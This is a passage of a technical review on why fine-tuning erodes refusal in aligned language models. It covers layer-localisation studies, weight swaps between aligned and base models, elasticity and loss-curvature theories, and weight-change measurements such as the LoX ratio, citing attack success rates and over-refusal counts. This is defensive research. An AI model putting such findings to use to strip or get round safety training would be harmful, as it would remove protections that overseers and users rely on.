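They also tried two new sets of harmless questions that tend to provoke refusals. For Llama 2, refusals peaked with the upper end at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with the published layer 14. For Llama 3, they peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28, compared with the published layer 12. For gemma, the curve was too smooth to locate an end even with the original questions. Li, Su and colleagues kept the lower end at its original estimate throughout, so they did not test it by scaling. There is therefore good evidence that harmful and harmless prompts begin to look different at a consistent depth, but little evidence that the weights relevant to refusal stop at layer 12 or 14.

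Over-refusal is also an ambiguous measure. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three aligned models. The classifiers separated malicious from benign prompts with high accuracy at many depths, so information about harm isn't confined to the middle layers. They also treated harmless prompts that models tend to refuse much like malicious ones. This gives some support for using over-refusal as an indicator, because the models seem to represent both kinds of prompt similarly. But scaling a layer could change how many harmless prompts the model refuses either by strengthening refusal itself or by altering how the model interprets a word like "kill".

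Deleting whole layers points to yet another location for refusal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) reports such a test on four models with 100 AdvBench prompts, as the first step of a defense called *layer-specific editing*. The layers whose removal let harmful requests succeed were mainly early ones, and almost none of the later layers mattered. But removing an early layer corrupts the input to every layer after it, which biases the test toward early layers. Some activation tests on fine-tuned models point to the last layers instead.

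### What a band in the activations says about weights

The hidden state after layer 10 depends on the weights in every layer up to that point, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Suppose alignment changed only the weights in layer 3, so that this layer now adds a faint signal when a request is harmful, and layers 6 to 12 amplify the signal with weights unchanged since pretraining. The curves would diverge at layer 6, and the method would identify a band from 6 to 12. Yet Δ_A would be zero throughout that band, so fine-tuning couldn't return those weights to their base values because they would already be at those values.

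The method can also miss weights that matter. Layers after the gap levels off may still contain the weights that turn a recognized harmful request into a refusal. Damage to those weights could stop the model from refusing while leaving the curves almost unchanged.

Scaling changes the weights, but as evidence about reversion it has the same limitation as pruning. In the earlier example with three weights, multiplying the aligned values by 0.8 gives a reversion fraction of only about 0.02, because most of the change is perpendicular to the direction from the aligned values to the pretrained ones.

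Such a band therefore shows where harmful and harmless prompts begin to differ at the last token in an aligned model. To find out whether refusal depends on the changes that alignment made to a layer, researchers have to restore that layer's pre-alignment weights and check whether the model still refuses.

### Exchanging weights between two versions of a model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one with less or none, and copied weight matrices from the aligned model into the other. In one hybrid they copied all the attention matrices (query, key, value and output), and in another all the MLP matrices. They also copied both kinds together in the first, middle or last five layers, or in one half of the network, and copied the MLPs alone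 in blocks of four layers.

They tested the hybrids on prompts that the aligned model had refused and its counterpart had answered, taking up to 30 each from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. To measure over-refusal, they selected harmless prompts in the same way. They inspected all the answers by hand. For one pair, they repeated the main tests with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

Zong and colleagues call the counterparts "base" models, but neither is clearly a base model in the sense of W_0. In one pair, the counterpart is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had further trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so its weights had already changed from their pretrained values. RealSafe-R1-7B, the aligned partner, is the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The difference between the two isolates the effect of safety training fairly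 well, which helps locate refusal, but it leaves out any changes made between pretraining and that stage.

In the other pair, the aligned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft, comes from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but its counterpart is listed as Llama-3.1-8B, the name of Meta's pretrained model. Either the counterpart is the pretrained model, and the difference between the two includes all of Meta's instruction and safety training as well as the extra round, or it is the instruct version and therefore not a base model.

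Even so, the exchange tests something closer to reversion than pruning does, because pruning sets weights to zero. Copying the aligned model's attention weights into the counterpart produces nearly the same model as returning the aligned model's MLPs to their earlier values. The only difference is that a few other weights, such as the input token embeddings, also keep the counterpart's values. For the returned weights, the reversion fraction is exactly 1 when measured against the counterpart instead of W_0.

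Read this way, the larger test on the RealSafe pair gives the following results.

| Copied from the aligned model | Returned to earlier values | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | All attention | 61 | 33 |
| All attention | All MLPs | 8 | 2 |
| Second half of the layers | First half | 44 | 7 |
| First half of the layers | Second half | 24 | 4 |
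| First, middle or last five layers | The other 23 | 8 in each case | 0 in each case |

### MLPs against attention

Returning the MLPs to their earlier values removed almost all refusal on these prompts, while doing the same to attention removed 39 of the 100 refusals. Zhou and colleagues returned only attention, so they did not test the MLPs. The changes to attention mattered less in both studies, but reversing them had a smaller effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where the model remained nearly as safe. The choice of prompts may explain part of this difference, since Zong and colleagues left out every harmful prompt that both models refused.

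The smaller tests show the same pattern. With aligned MLPs, the RealSafe hybrid refused 19, 17 and 27 of 30 prompts on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, compared with 5, 2 and 10 with aligned attention. The hybrid from the Llama pair refused 21, 4 and 17 with aligned MLPs, and 5, 0 and 0 with aligned attention. On SGXSTest, using all the aligned MLPs restored little of the Llama model's refusal.

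The MLPs' larger effect on refusal is probably due partly to their size. They hold about seven times as many weights as attention in this Qwen architecture and about four times as many in Llama 3.1, so copying them transfers much more of what safety training changed. The experiment shows that the MLP changes as a whole matter more for refusal, but not that a typical changed weight in an MLP matters more than one in attention.

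The aligned MLPs also transferred over-refusal. The RealSafe hybrid that had them refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, so part of what they transferred was general caution. The Llama hybrid refused no harmless TwinPrompt requests, but only five had passed the selection, and it refused 3 of 18 on SGXSTest.

### Middle layers against the rest

Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which would fit the bands for the Llama and gemma models. Their greedy search starts from the counterpart and repeatedly adds whichever aligned MLP block raises refusal most. It added layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and prompt collection.

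The individual counts are weaker evidence. In the Llama pair, no single block produced any refusals on SGXSTest, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided which block was chosen. In the RealSafe pair, five of the seven blocks tied at three refusals on SGXSTest. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100 and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference that chance could easily explain.

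Their experiments with copying whole layers also don't show that refusal is concentrated in the middle. In the larger test, the middle five layers of the RealSafe model transferred no more refusal than the first or last five. Its second half transferred more than its first half, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred more, with 18, 2 and 10 refusals out of 30, compared with 0, 2 and 0 for the second half.

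The hybrids' answers also vary from run to run, because Zong and colleagues sampled them with some randomness. They added the seven RealSafe blocks in three different orders and measured over-refusal after each addition. The finished hybrid is the same whatever the order, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts. They stress that adding an aligned block can reduce refusal, for instance from 64 to 61 out of 100 with the seventh block, but a drop that small could easily be due to sampling.

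The evidence that the blocks work in combination is firmer. In the Llama pair, no single MLP block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, and the eight individual results add up to 3. All eight blocks together produced 21. On AdvBench, the individual results add up to 1, and the full set produced 17. Refusal in that model seems to need changes across much of the network, which is hard to reconcile with a single band.

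This also limits what the single-block results imply about reversion. Copying one aligned block into the counterpart amounts to returning everything except that block to its earlier values. The more relevant test would return only one block of the aligned model. The last step of each greedy search comes closest. It compares two hybrids, one with all MLPs aligned and one with a single block of MLPs left at its earlier values, though attention has its earlier values in both. In the larger RealSafe test, leaving the MLPs of layers 0 to 3 at their earlier values did not reduce refusals. In the Llama pair, leaving the MLPs of layers 20 to 23 at their earlier values lowered refusals from 21 to 12 on TwinPrompt and from 17 to 12 on AdvBench. The searches always added layers 8 to 11 first, so they never tested returning only those layers.

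A hybrid also combines parts that never trained together, so some refusal may disappear because the parts work badly together, regardless of how much each contributes to refusal. Still, the RealSafe results suggest that returning all the MLP weights to their values before safety training would remove most refusal on the selected prompts. They don't show that fine-tuning returns the weights to those values, since fine-tuning could end refusal by moving them only a small part of the way back, or in another direction.

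## Theories of why further training undoes alignment

Copying weights between models can return them to their earlier values, but neither of two theories of why further training undoes alignment predicts that ordinary fine-tuning will return safety-critical weights to their pretrained values. According to the first theory, elasticity, a fine-tuned model drifts back toward its pretrained behavior because it learned from far more pretraining data than alignment data. According to the second, the curvature of the training loss steers fine-tuning into the few directions where refusal is fragile.

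### Elasticity and the size of the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a compression program. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. Training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. In the paper's simplified account, the learned probabilities are an average over the datasets, weighted by size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the average almost entirely reflects the pretraining text.

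They then add a small third dataset to represent fine-tuning, and calculate how the fit to the other two changes. Their main theorem is that the fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size:

(size of pretraining data) × (change in its fit) ≈ (size of alignment data) × (change in its fit)

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and alignment to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further training changes the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They conclude that a model trained further loses its alignment and keeps what it learned in pretraining.

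The predicted ratio between the changes in loss is plausible, but their direction doesn't follow. The claim is that the fit to both datasets gets worse. However, a model that has fitted the combined data is at the minimum of its average loss, where a small change to the weights leaves that average almost the same. If the loss on the alignment data rises slightly, the loss on the pretraining data must therefore fall by about a ten-thousandth as much, and the reverse is equally possible. Fine-tuning would weaken alignment if its data resembled pretraining text, and strengthen it if they resembled the alignment examples. The argument explains why alignment is easy to change, but not why the change should always be toward pretrained behavior.

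The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them in sequence. During fine-tuning, the gradient comes only from the user's data, so the pretraining data can influence the result only through the weights that fine-tuning starts from.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two forms of elasticity. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior during alignment. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly to its pretrained behavior when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned.

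To test for resistance, researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B) and saved each one at three points during training. They collected answers from each saved version, then trained the versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. With a general instruction dataset, Llama-2-7B had a loss of 0.167 when the third version was trained on the first version's answers, and 0.235 when the first was trained on the third's. With safety data the gaps were smaller, from 0.0007 to 0.043.

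This is weak evidence of resistance, because the two directions used different answers as training text. If the earlier version writes more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even without resistance. Every saved version also differed from the base model already, so none of these runs measured a return to it.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained distribution. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones dropped faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of TinyLlama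 with more pretraining showed the same pattern.

However, the second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so it would have moved the models toward their pretrained behavior even without any pull from pretraining. A pull toward a shared starting point also wouldn't explain why the models that had been safest ended up least safe, because it would bring the models' scores together.

The experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* avoid part of this problem, because in some runs the second dataset was unrelated to safety. Safety still declined in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It declined faster in models trained on a fixed refusal template than in models trained on varied refusals, even when both started from the same safety score.

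The explanation offered there is that each training step raises the probability of the tokens in the new data and lowers the probabilities the model currently assigns to others. It doesn't involve a pull from pretraining data. Training weakens refusals more in a model that has concentrated its probability on a few stock refusals than in one that refuses in many ways. The same reasoning applies to models trained to misbehave, which did return to their baseline after a few steps on benign data. They rebounded quickly however long the first stage of training had lasted, in contrast to Ji and colleagues' result.

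Among models whose safety had fallen back to the pretrained level, those with longer initial alignment training re-aligned faster. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because models that had fully returned to the pretrained distribution should all learn at the same rate.

### From behavior to weights

Ji and colleagues define a successful return, which they call inverse alignment, as training a model on a small dataset until its behavior or output probabilities are within a chosen distance of the original model's. They did not measure how the weights moved, and a model could meet this definition through reversion, sideways change or bypass. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) goes further and proposes that early training sets a lasting direction for reversion.

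In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended elasticity to individual training examples. They suspected that reversion comes mainly from examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's prediction is far from the target answer. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a benign instruction dataset. The 3,000 were those with the largest gradients, a random sample, or those closest to the median gradient.

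They then measured how far each model's output probabilities were from those of the pretrained and aligned models, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Examples chosen | ASR after training | KL to pretrained | KL to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
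| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left the outputs closest to the pretrained model's. Still, the most damaged Llama model remained much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one. The shift toward the pretrained model may also reflect changes in style as much as in safety. In a sample that Bach and colleagues inspected, answers in the large-gradient examples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the median group. Training a wordy chat model on very short answers shifts its output probabilities whether or not its refusals change.

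They also looked for reversion in the weights by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the base weights, W_0 − W_A. They used only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the model. In the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the cosine similarity for one attention matrix averaged 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. In the middle layers, it was close to 0.

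Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support for reversion, but under their definition of the gradient, a positive similarity means that the training step points away from the base weights. A gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For the whole last layer of the Llama model, the average similarities were −0.008 and −0.005, which is almost exactly perpendicular. These experiments therefore show output probabilities moving toward the pretrained model's, but they don't provide clear evidence that the weights did.

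### Fisher information and the Alignment Instability Condition

According to the curvature theory, a fine-tuning update can start out perpendicular to the fragile directions in weight space, the ones refusal depends on, and turn toward them as training continues. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* for why benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal. If refusal depends on a small number of directions among billions, an unrelated update should miss them almost entirely. A random update to a model with 7 billion weights, for example, puts on average only one seven-millionth of its squared length into any given set of 1,000 directions.

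To define those directions, they use Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's outputs. Write π(y | x) for the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The Fisher information matrix is

F = average of [∇log π(y | x)] [∇log π(y | x)]ᵀ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the average is over prompts and the model's own answers. For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the weights move along v. On prompts that test refusal, a small weight change Δ then produces a loss of about

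loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

This loss is the KL divergence between the aligned model's answers and the changed model's answers. If F is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of 0.1 increases the loss by 0.5 along the first and by 0.00005 along the second. Guo and colleagues use the same formula and estimate the curvature of refusal in real models.

The sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the largest Fisher values. Let P be the projection onto this subspace, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Springer and colleagues say that a model meets the Alignment Instability Condition when three things hold:

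1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the d directions has a Fisher value of at least λ, and the values of all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns toward the subspace as training proceeds, so ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

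The product Hg describes how the gradient g changes as the weights move along g. Multiplying Hg by F^(1/2) emphasizes changes in the most sensitive directions.

### Why the loss would grow with the fourth power of time

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be an ordinary weight and y a sensitive one, both 0 in the aligned model, and suppose that fine-tuning minimizes −x − 0.2xy. At the start, only increasing x lowers this loss, so the first step changes only x. Once x is above 0, increasing y lowers the loss too, so later steps increase both weights.

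Measure training time t as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At first x grows in proportion to time, so x ≈ t. The weight y then grows at a rate of about 0.2t, which brings it to about 0.1t². If the Fisher value along y is 100, the loss on refusals is

½ × 100 × (0.1t²)² = 0.5t⁴

The loss is about 0.03 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

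In the general case, loss grows with the square of movement in the sensitive subspace. That movement, weighted by F^(1/2), grows as γt²/2, and squaring it and halving the result gives a loss of about γ²t⁴/8. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, movement grows with t and loss with t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 4 instead of 16. Springer and colleagues expect this early overlap for tasks that directly change safety-related behavior.

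None of this depends on the base model's position in weight space. In the example, changing the fine-tuning loss to −x + 0.2xy would bring y to −0.1 at t = 1 instead of 0.1, with the same loss on refusals. Suppose alignment had moved y from −0.5 to 0. A shift to −0.1 undoes a fifth of that move, so the reversion fraction on y is 0.2. A shift to 0.1 moves y further from its base value, so the fraction is −0.2.

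The same is true for any number of weights, because ½ΔᵀFΔ has the same value for Δ and −Δ. The theory predicts movement in sensitive directions, which would be evidence against a pure bypass if those directions are the safety-critical ones. But it doesn't predict whether the movement is toward the base weights, away from them or in some other direction. Nor does it predict that the model will comply with harmful requests, since a model that became more cautious would also incur a loss by departing from the aligned model's answers.

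### Gaps in the proof

The fourth-power law does not follow from the proof as written. The lower bound on the loss includes an error term that grows with the cube of the total distance the weights have moved. Since that distance grows with t, the bound is a t⁴ term minus a t³ term, up to constants. Early in training the t³ term is larger, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. At t = 0.01, for example, t³ is 100 times t⁴. A tighter estimate of the error might repair the proof, but Springer and colleagues don't provide one.

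The gradient's small initial overlap causes another difficulty. In their theorem on movement, the turning effect outweighs this overlap only after t = 2ε/γ, but the approximation holds only for small t. The three conditions don't guarantee that any training time is both late enough for the first requirement and early enough for the second. In an appendix, they let the sensitive directions rotate during training, which subtracts another term that grows with t². The law then also requires the coupling to be stronger than the rotation.

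The smooth quadratic shape is also an assumption. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes basins in weight space. Models inside a basin perform almost identically, and models outside lose their abilities. Bach and colleagues adopt a similar picture for safety, with a flat interior and a sharp edge, which a quadratic does not have.

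These pictures are partly compatible, because random weight changes mostly miss a small sensitive subspace and so would make the interior look flat even if one existed. The refusal rate can also drop suddenly while the underlying probabilities change smoothly, as soon as a helpful opening becomes more likely than "I'm sorry", so a sudden drop isn't evidence for a fourth power in particular.

### What the experiments tested

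Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for separate blocks of weights from 100 safe answers, compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. Some of this concentration was unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so the decline among those 100 is more informative. The researchers didn't measure γ, because it required too much computation, and they didn't track the loss over time to see whether it followed t⁴.

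They tested whether movement in sensitive directions correlates with harm. They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
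| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The researchers computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each model, where Δ is the compressed weight change. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the harmful dataset and the two bad-advice datasets than for the ordinary ones. It didn't clearly separate the selected instructions from the ordinary data, even though the selected instructions did much more damage in the Llama model. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

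The score is also a poor test of the proposed mechanism because it uses only the total weight change from fine-tuning. It can't show whether the weights moved along the sensitive directions from the first step or turned toward them later. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk from the dataset before fine-tuning, but the formula requires the weights after fine-tuning.

### Whether the damage is inevitable

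Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but even a sound proof would cover only models and tasks that meet all three conditions, and they haven't shown that the third holds in any real model. Their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness conflicts with the LoRA results for the Llama model, whose harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries and on mathematics. Refusal also persisted in many of Cao and colleagues' benign fine-tunes.

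The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o and 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. When this misbehavior appeared, it came late in training and resulted from overtraining rather than from learning the task. A loss of alignment that starts slowly and then accelerates would fit that pattern, but so would many other curves. If the same is true of refusal, a developer could avoid much of the damage by stopping earlier.

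### Training on pretraining data after fine-tuning

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a small controlled experiment on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a narrow dataset mixed with different amounts of pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data again and measured how much each step damaged the fine-tuned behavior.

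They split the damage from each step into two parts. If the step is Δ, and the loss on the fine-tuning data has gradient a and second-derivative matrix B, then

change in loss ≈ a·Δ + ½ΔᵀBΔ

The first part is positive when the new training directly conflicts with the old. The second depends on curvature and can be positive even when the step is perpendicular to the gradient, so that the first part is 0. The second part mattered more as the share of narrow data in the fine-tuning mix grew, and the curvature along the direction of the new training steps rose steadily with that share. Training on pretraining data can therefore erase a fine-tuned behavior without directly opposing it.

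The Pythia result supports the idea that behaviors with a sharply curved loss are fragile. It doesn't test the coupling in the Alignment Instability Condition, which concerns how the curvature of the new training loss bends the path of the weights. The Pythia experiment instead concerns the curvature of the loss on the old behavior, which determines how much a given step raises that loss. Applying the result to refusal would also mean extrapolating from a very small model and a narrow fine-tune to the safety training of a chat model.

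The researchers call the second stage "reversion" because it uses pretraining data again, but reusing that data doesn't guarantee that the weights move back toward their earlier values. Even when the model trains on the data that elasticity treats as the source of the pull, the curvature term is the same for a step toward the earlier weights as for an equal step away from them.

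## Measurements of how far and which way the weights move

Researchers can't tell from theory which way fine-tuning moves the weights, so they have to compare the base, aligned and fine-tuned weights directly. They first need to know which weights alignment changed, because only those can return to their pretrained values.

### Which weights alignment changed

Developers usually start alignment with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of answers that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after each stage. They count direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning.

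Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. A chat model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning therefore differs from its base model in the large majority of its weights, mostly because of SFT. If the model learned to refuse mainly during reinforcement learning, most of its weights contain no refusal-specific change for later fine-tuning to undo. One developer applied preference training directly to a pretrained Mistral model, which left 76.9% of the weights at their base values.

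The kind of data seems to affect how many weights change more than the training method does. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT on selected answers the model had written itself left 91% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn answers to which it already assigns high probability.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most developers run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each reinforcement learning step, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. The format rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has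 to move by about 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate.

During training, a 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates these small changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of the weights in such a copy stayed the same after an update. But the rounded values are what matter for reversion, because a bfloat16 model computes with them.

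Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which hides some real changes in weights whose magnitude is below about 0.002. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. It finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but the exact share depends on the test and the models.

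### Whether those weights are the safety-critical ones

Rounding probably makes the weights in a set S chosen by pruning less likely than average to have changed during reinforcement learning, so many of them could be unchanged. The SNIP and Wanda scores both increase with the size of a weight, and a larger weight needs a larger change to alter its rounded value. No published study appears to have compared a pruning mask with the changed weights one by one.

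*Perturbation Probing* makes the closest comparison, between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version. All the weight changes above the detection threshold were in attention, so none were in the 50 MLP neurons identified as important for refusal. The paper proposes that alignment changed attention so that it sends signals through neurons that already existed.

The threshold matters here because SFT normally changes nearly every weight slightly. The MLPs of the chat model probably changed too, just by less. Small MLP changes can matter a great deal, and refusal needn't depend on the largest alignment changes. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training changes MLP weights only minimally, but that these changes specifically alter how the model processes unsafe inputs. This would also explain why Zong and colleagues could remove most refusal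 by returning the MLPs to their earlier values.

Studies also disagree about where the changes are. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over almost all layers and matrices, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes intermediate layers. The second result seems to match the proposed safety layers, but it comes from models trained with automatically checked rewards, such as rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, so it doesn't show where training changes refusal.

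### The LoX ratio

Perin and colleagues based their method, LoX, on the few directions in which alignment changed the weights most, rather than on a count of changed weights. This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates were over 99% full rank, which means the updates used nearly all available directions.

However, a rank count gives little information about which directions dominate, because an update can be nearly full rank and still have a few dominant directions. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), one common count gave 97% of full rank for an SFT update and 99.6% for pure noise. But the strongest direction in the SFT update held 4.2% of the update's squared length, 6.6 times the share held by the strongest direction in noise.

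For each weight matrix, Perin and colleagues apply SVD to Δ_A and take the top k output directions as the columns of U_k. They call the space these directions span the safety subspace. The part of a matrix M that lies in it is

Proj_k(M) = U_k U_kᵀ M

They then compute two ratios:

R_align = ‖Proj_k(Δ_A)‖ / ‖Δ_A‖

R_ft = ‖Proj_k(Δ_A + Δ_F)‖ / ‖Δ_A + Δ_F‖

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. R_align is the length of the part of the alignment update inside the subspace, divided by the length of the whole update. R_ft is the same ratio for Δ_A + Δ_F = W_F − W_0, the fine-tuned model's total change from the base model. If R_ft/R_align is below 1, the top alignment directions make up a smaller share of the total change after fine-tuning than before it.

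Perin and colleagues aligned four versions of Llama-2-7B with DPO, using between 22,500 and 65,600 preference examples. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. They computed the ratios for k = 10, 100, 500 and 2,000, and averaged them over all weight matrices. R_ft/R_align was below 1 in every case.

Lower ratios also went with larger increases in attack success rate (ASR), most clearly for small k. After fine-tuning, the model aligned with the least data had an ASR of 33%, compared with 15% for the model aligned with the most. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erodes safety by counteracting the top directions of the alignment update.

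A falling ratio doesn't establish this, because anything added outside the subspace also lowers it. If Δ_A has length 1 and R_align is 0.8, the part of Δ_A inside the subspace has length 0.8 and the part outside has length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

If fine-tuning adds an update of length 1 outside the subspace and perpendicular to Δ_A, the total change has length √2, or about 1.41. R_ft is then 0.8/1.41 = 0.57, and dividing by 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.71, even though none of the alignment update has been undone. If fine-tuning instead undoes half of the part inside the subspace, a length of 0.4 remains inside and 0.6 outside. The total length is then 0.72, R_ft is 0.55 and the ratio is 0.69.

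| What fine-tuning does | Length inside | Length outside | R_ft/R_align | Reversion fraction inside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a perpendicular update of length 1 outside | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Undoes half of the part inside | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Undoes half of the whole alignment update | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strengthens the part inside by a quarter and adds length 1 outside | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.81 | −0.25 |

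If fine-tuning undoes half of every alignment change, both parts shrink equally and the ratio stays at 1, so the ratio can miss reversion entirely. The ratio can also fall without reversion, as in the last row, where fine-tuning has pushed the weights further in the direction of alignment. Any fine-tuning update whose direction is unrelated to Δ_A will usually lower the ratio, because the subspace was chosen to contain as much of Δ_A as possible.

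All four models could show the reported correlation with ASR without any reversion. More alignment data probably produced a longer Δ_A, so a fine-tuning update of the same size would dilute it less and leave a higher ratio. The extra data could also have made refusal more robust for unrelated reasons.

### Strengthening the alignment update

Perin and colleagues also changed the aligned weights before fine-tuning, which gives stronger evidence that these directions matter. They first looked for the fewest directions that preserve the aligned model's safety. Adding only the top six directions of Δ_A to the base weights brought the ASR within one percentage point of the aligned model's. In that model, fine-tuning could in principle undo the rest of the alignment update without removing refusal.

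They then moved the aligned weights further along those six directions:

W_LoX = W_A + α Proj_6(Δ_A), with α = 1.25

Finally, they fine-tuned the original and strengthened models on the same datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, original model | ASR, strengthened model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics (benign) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions (benign) | 32% | 9% |
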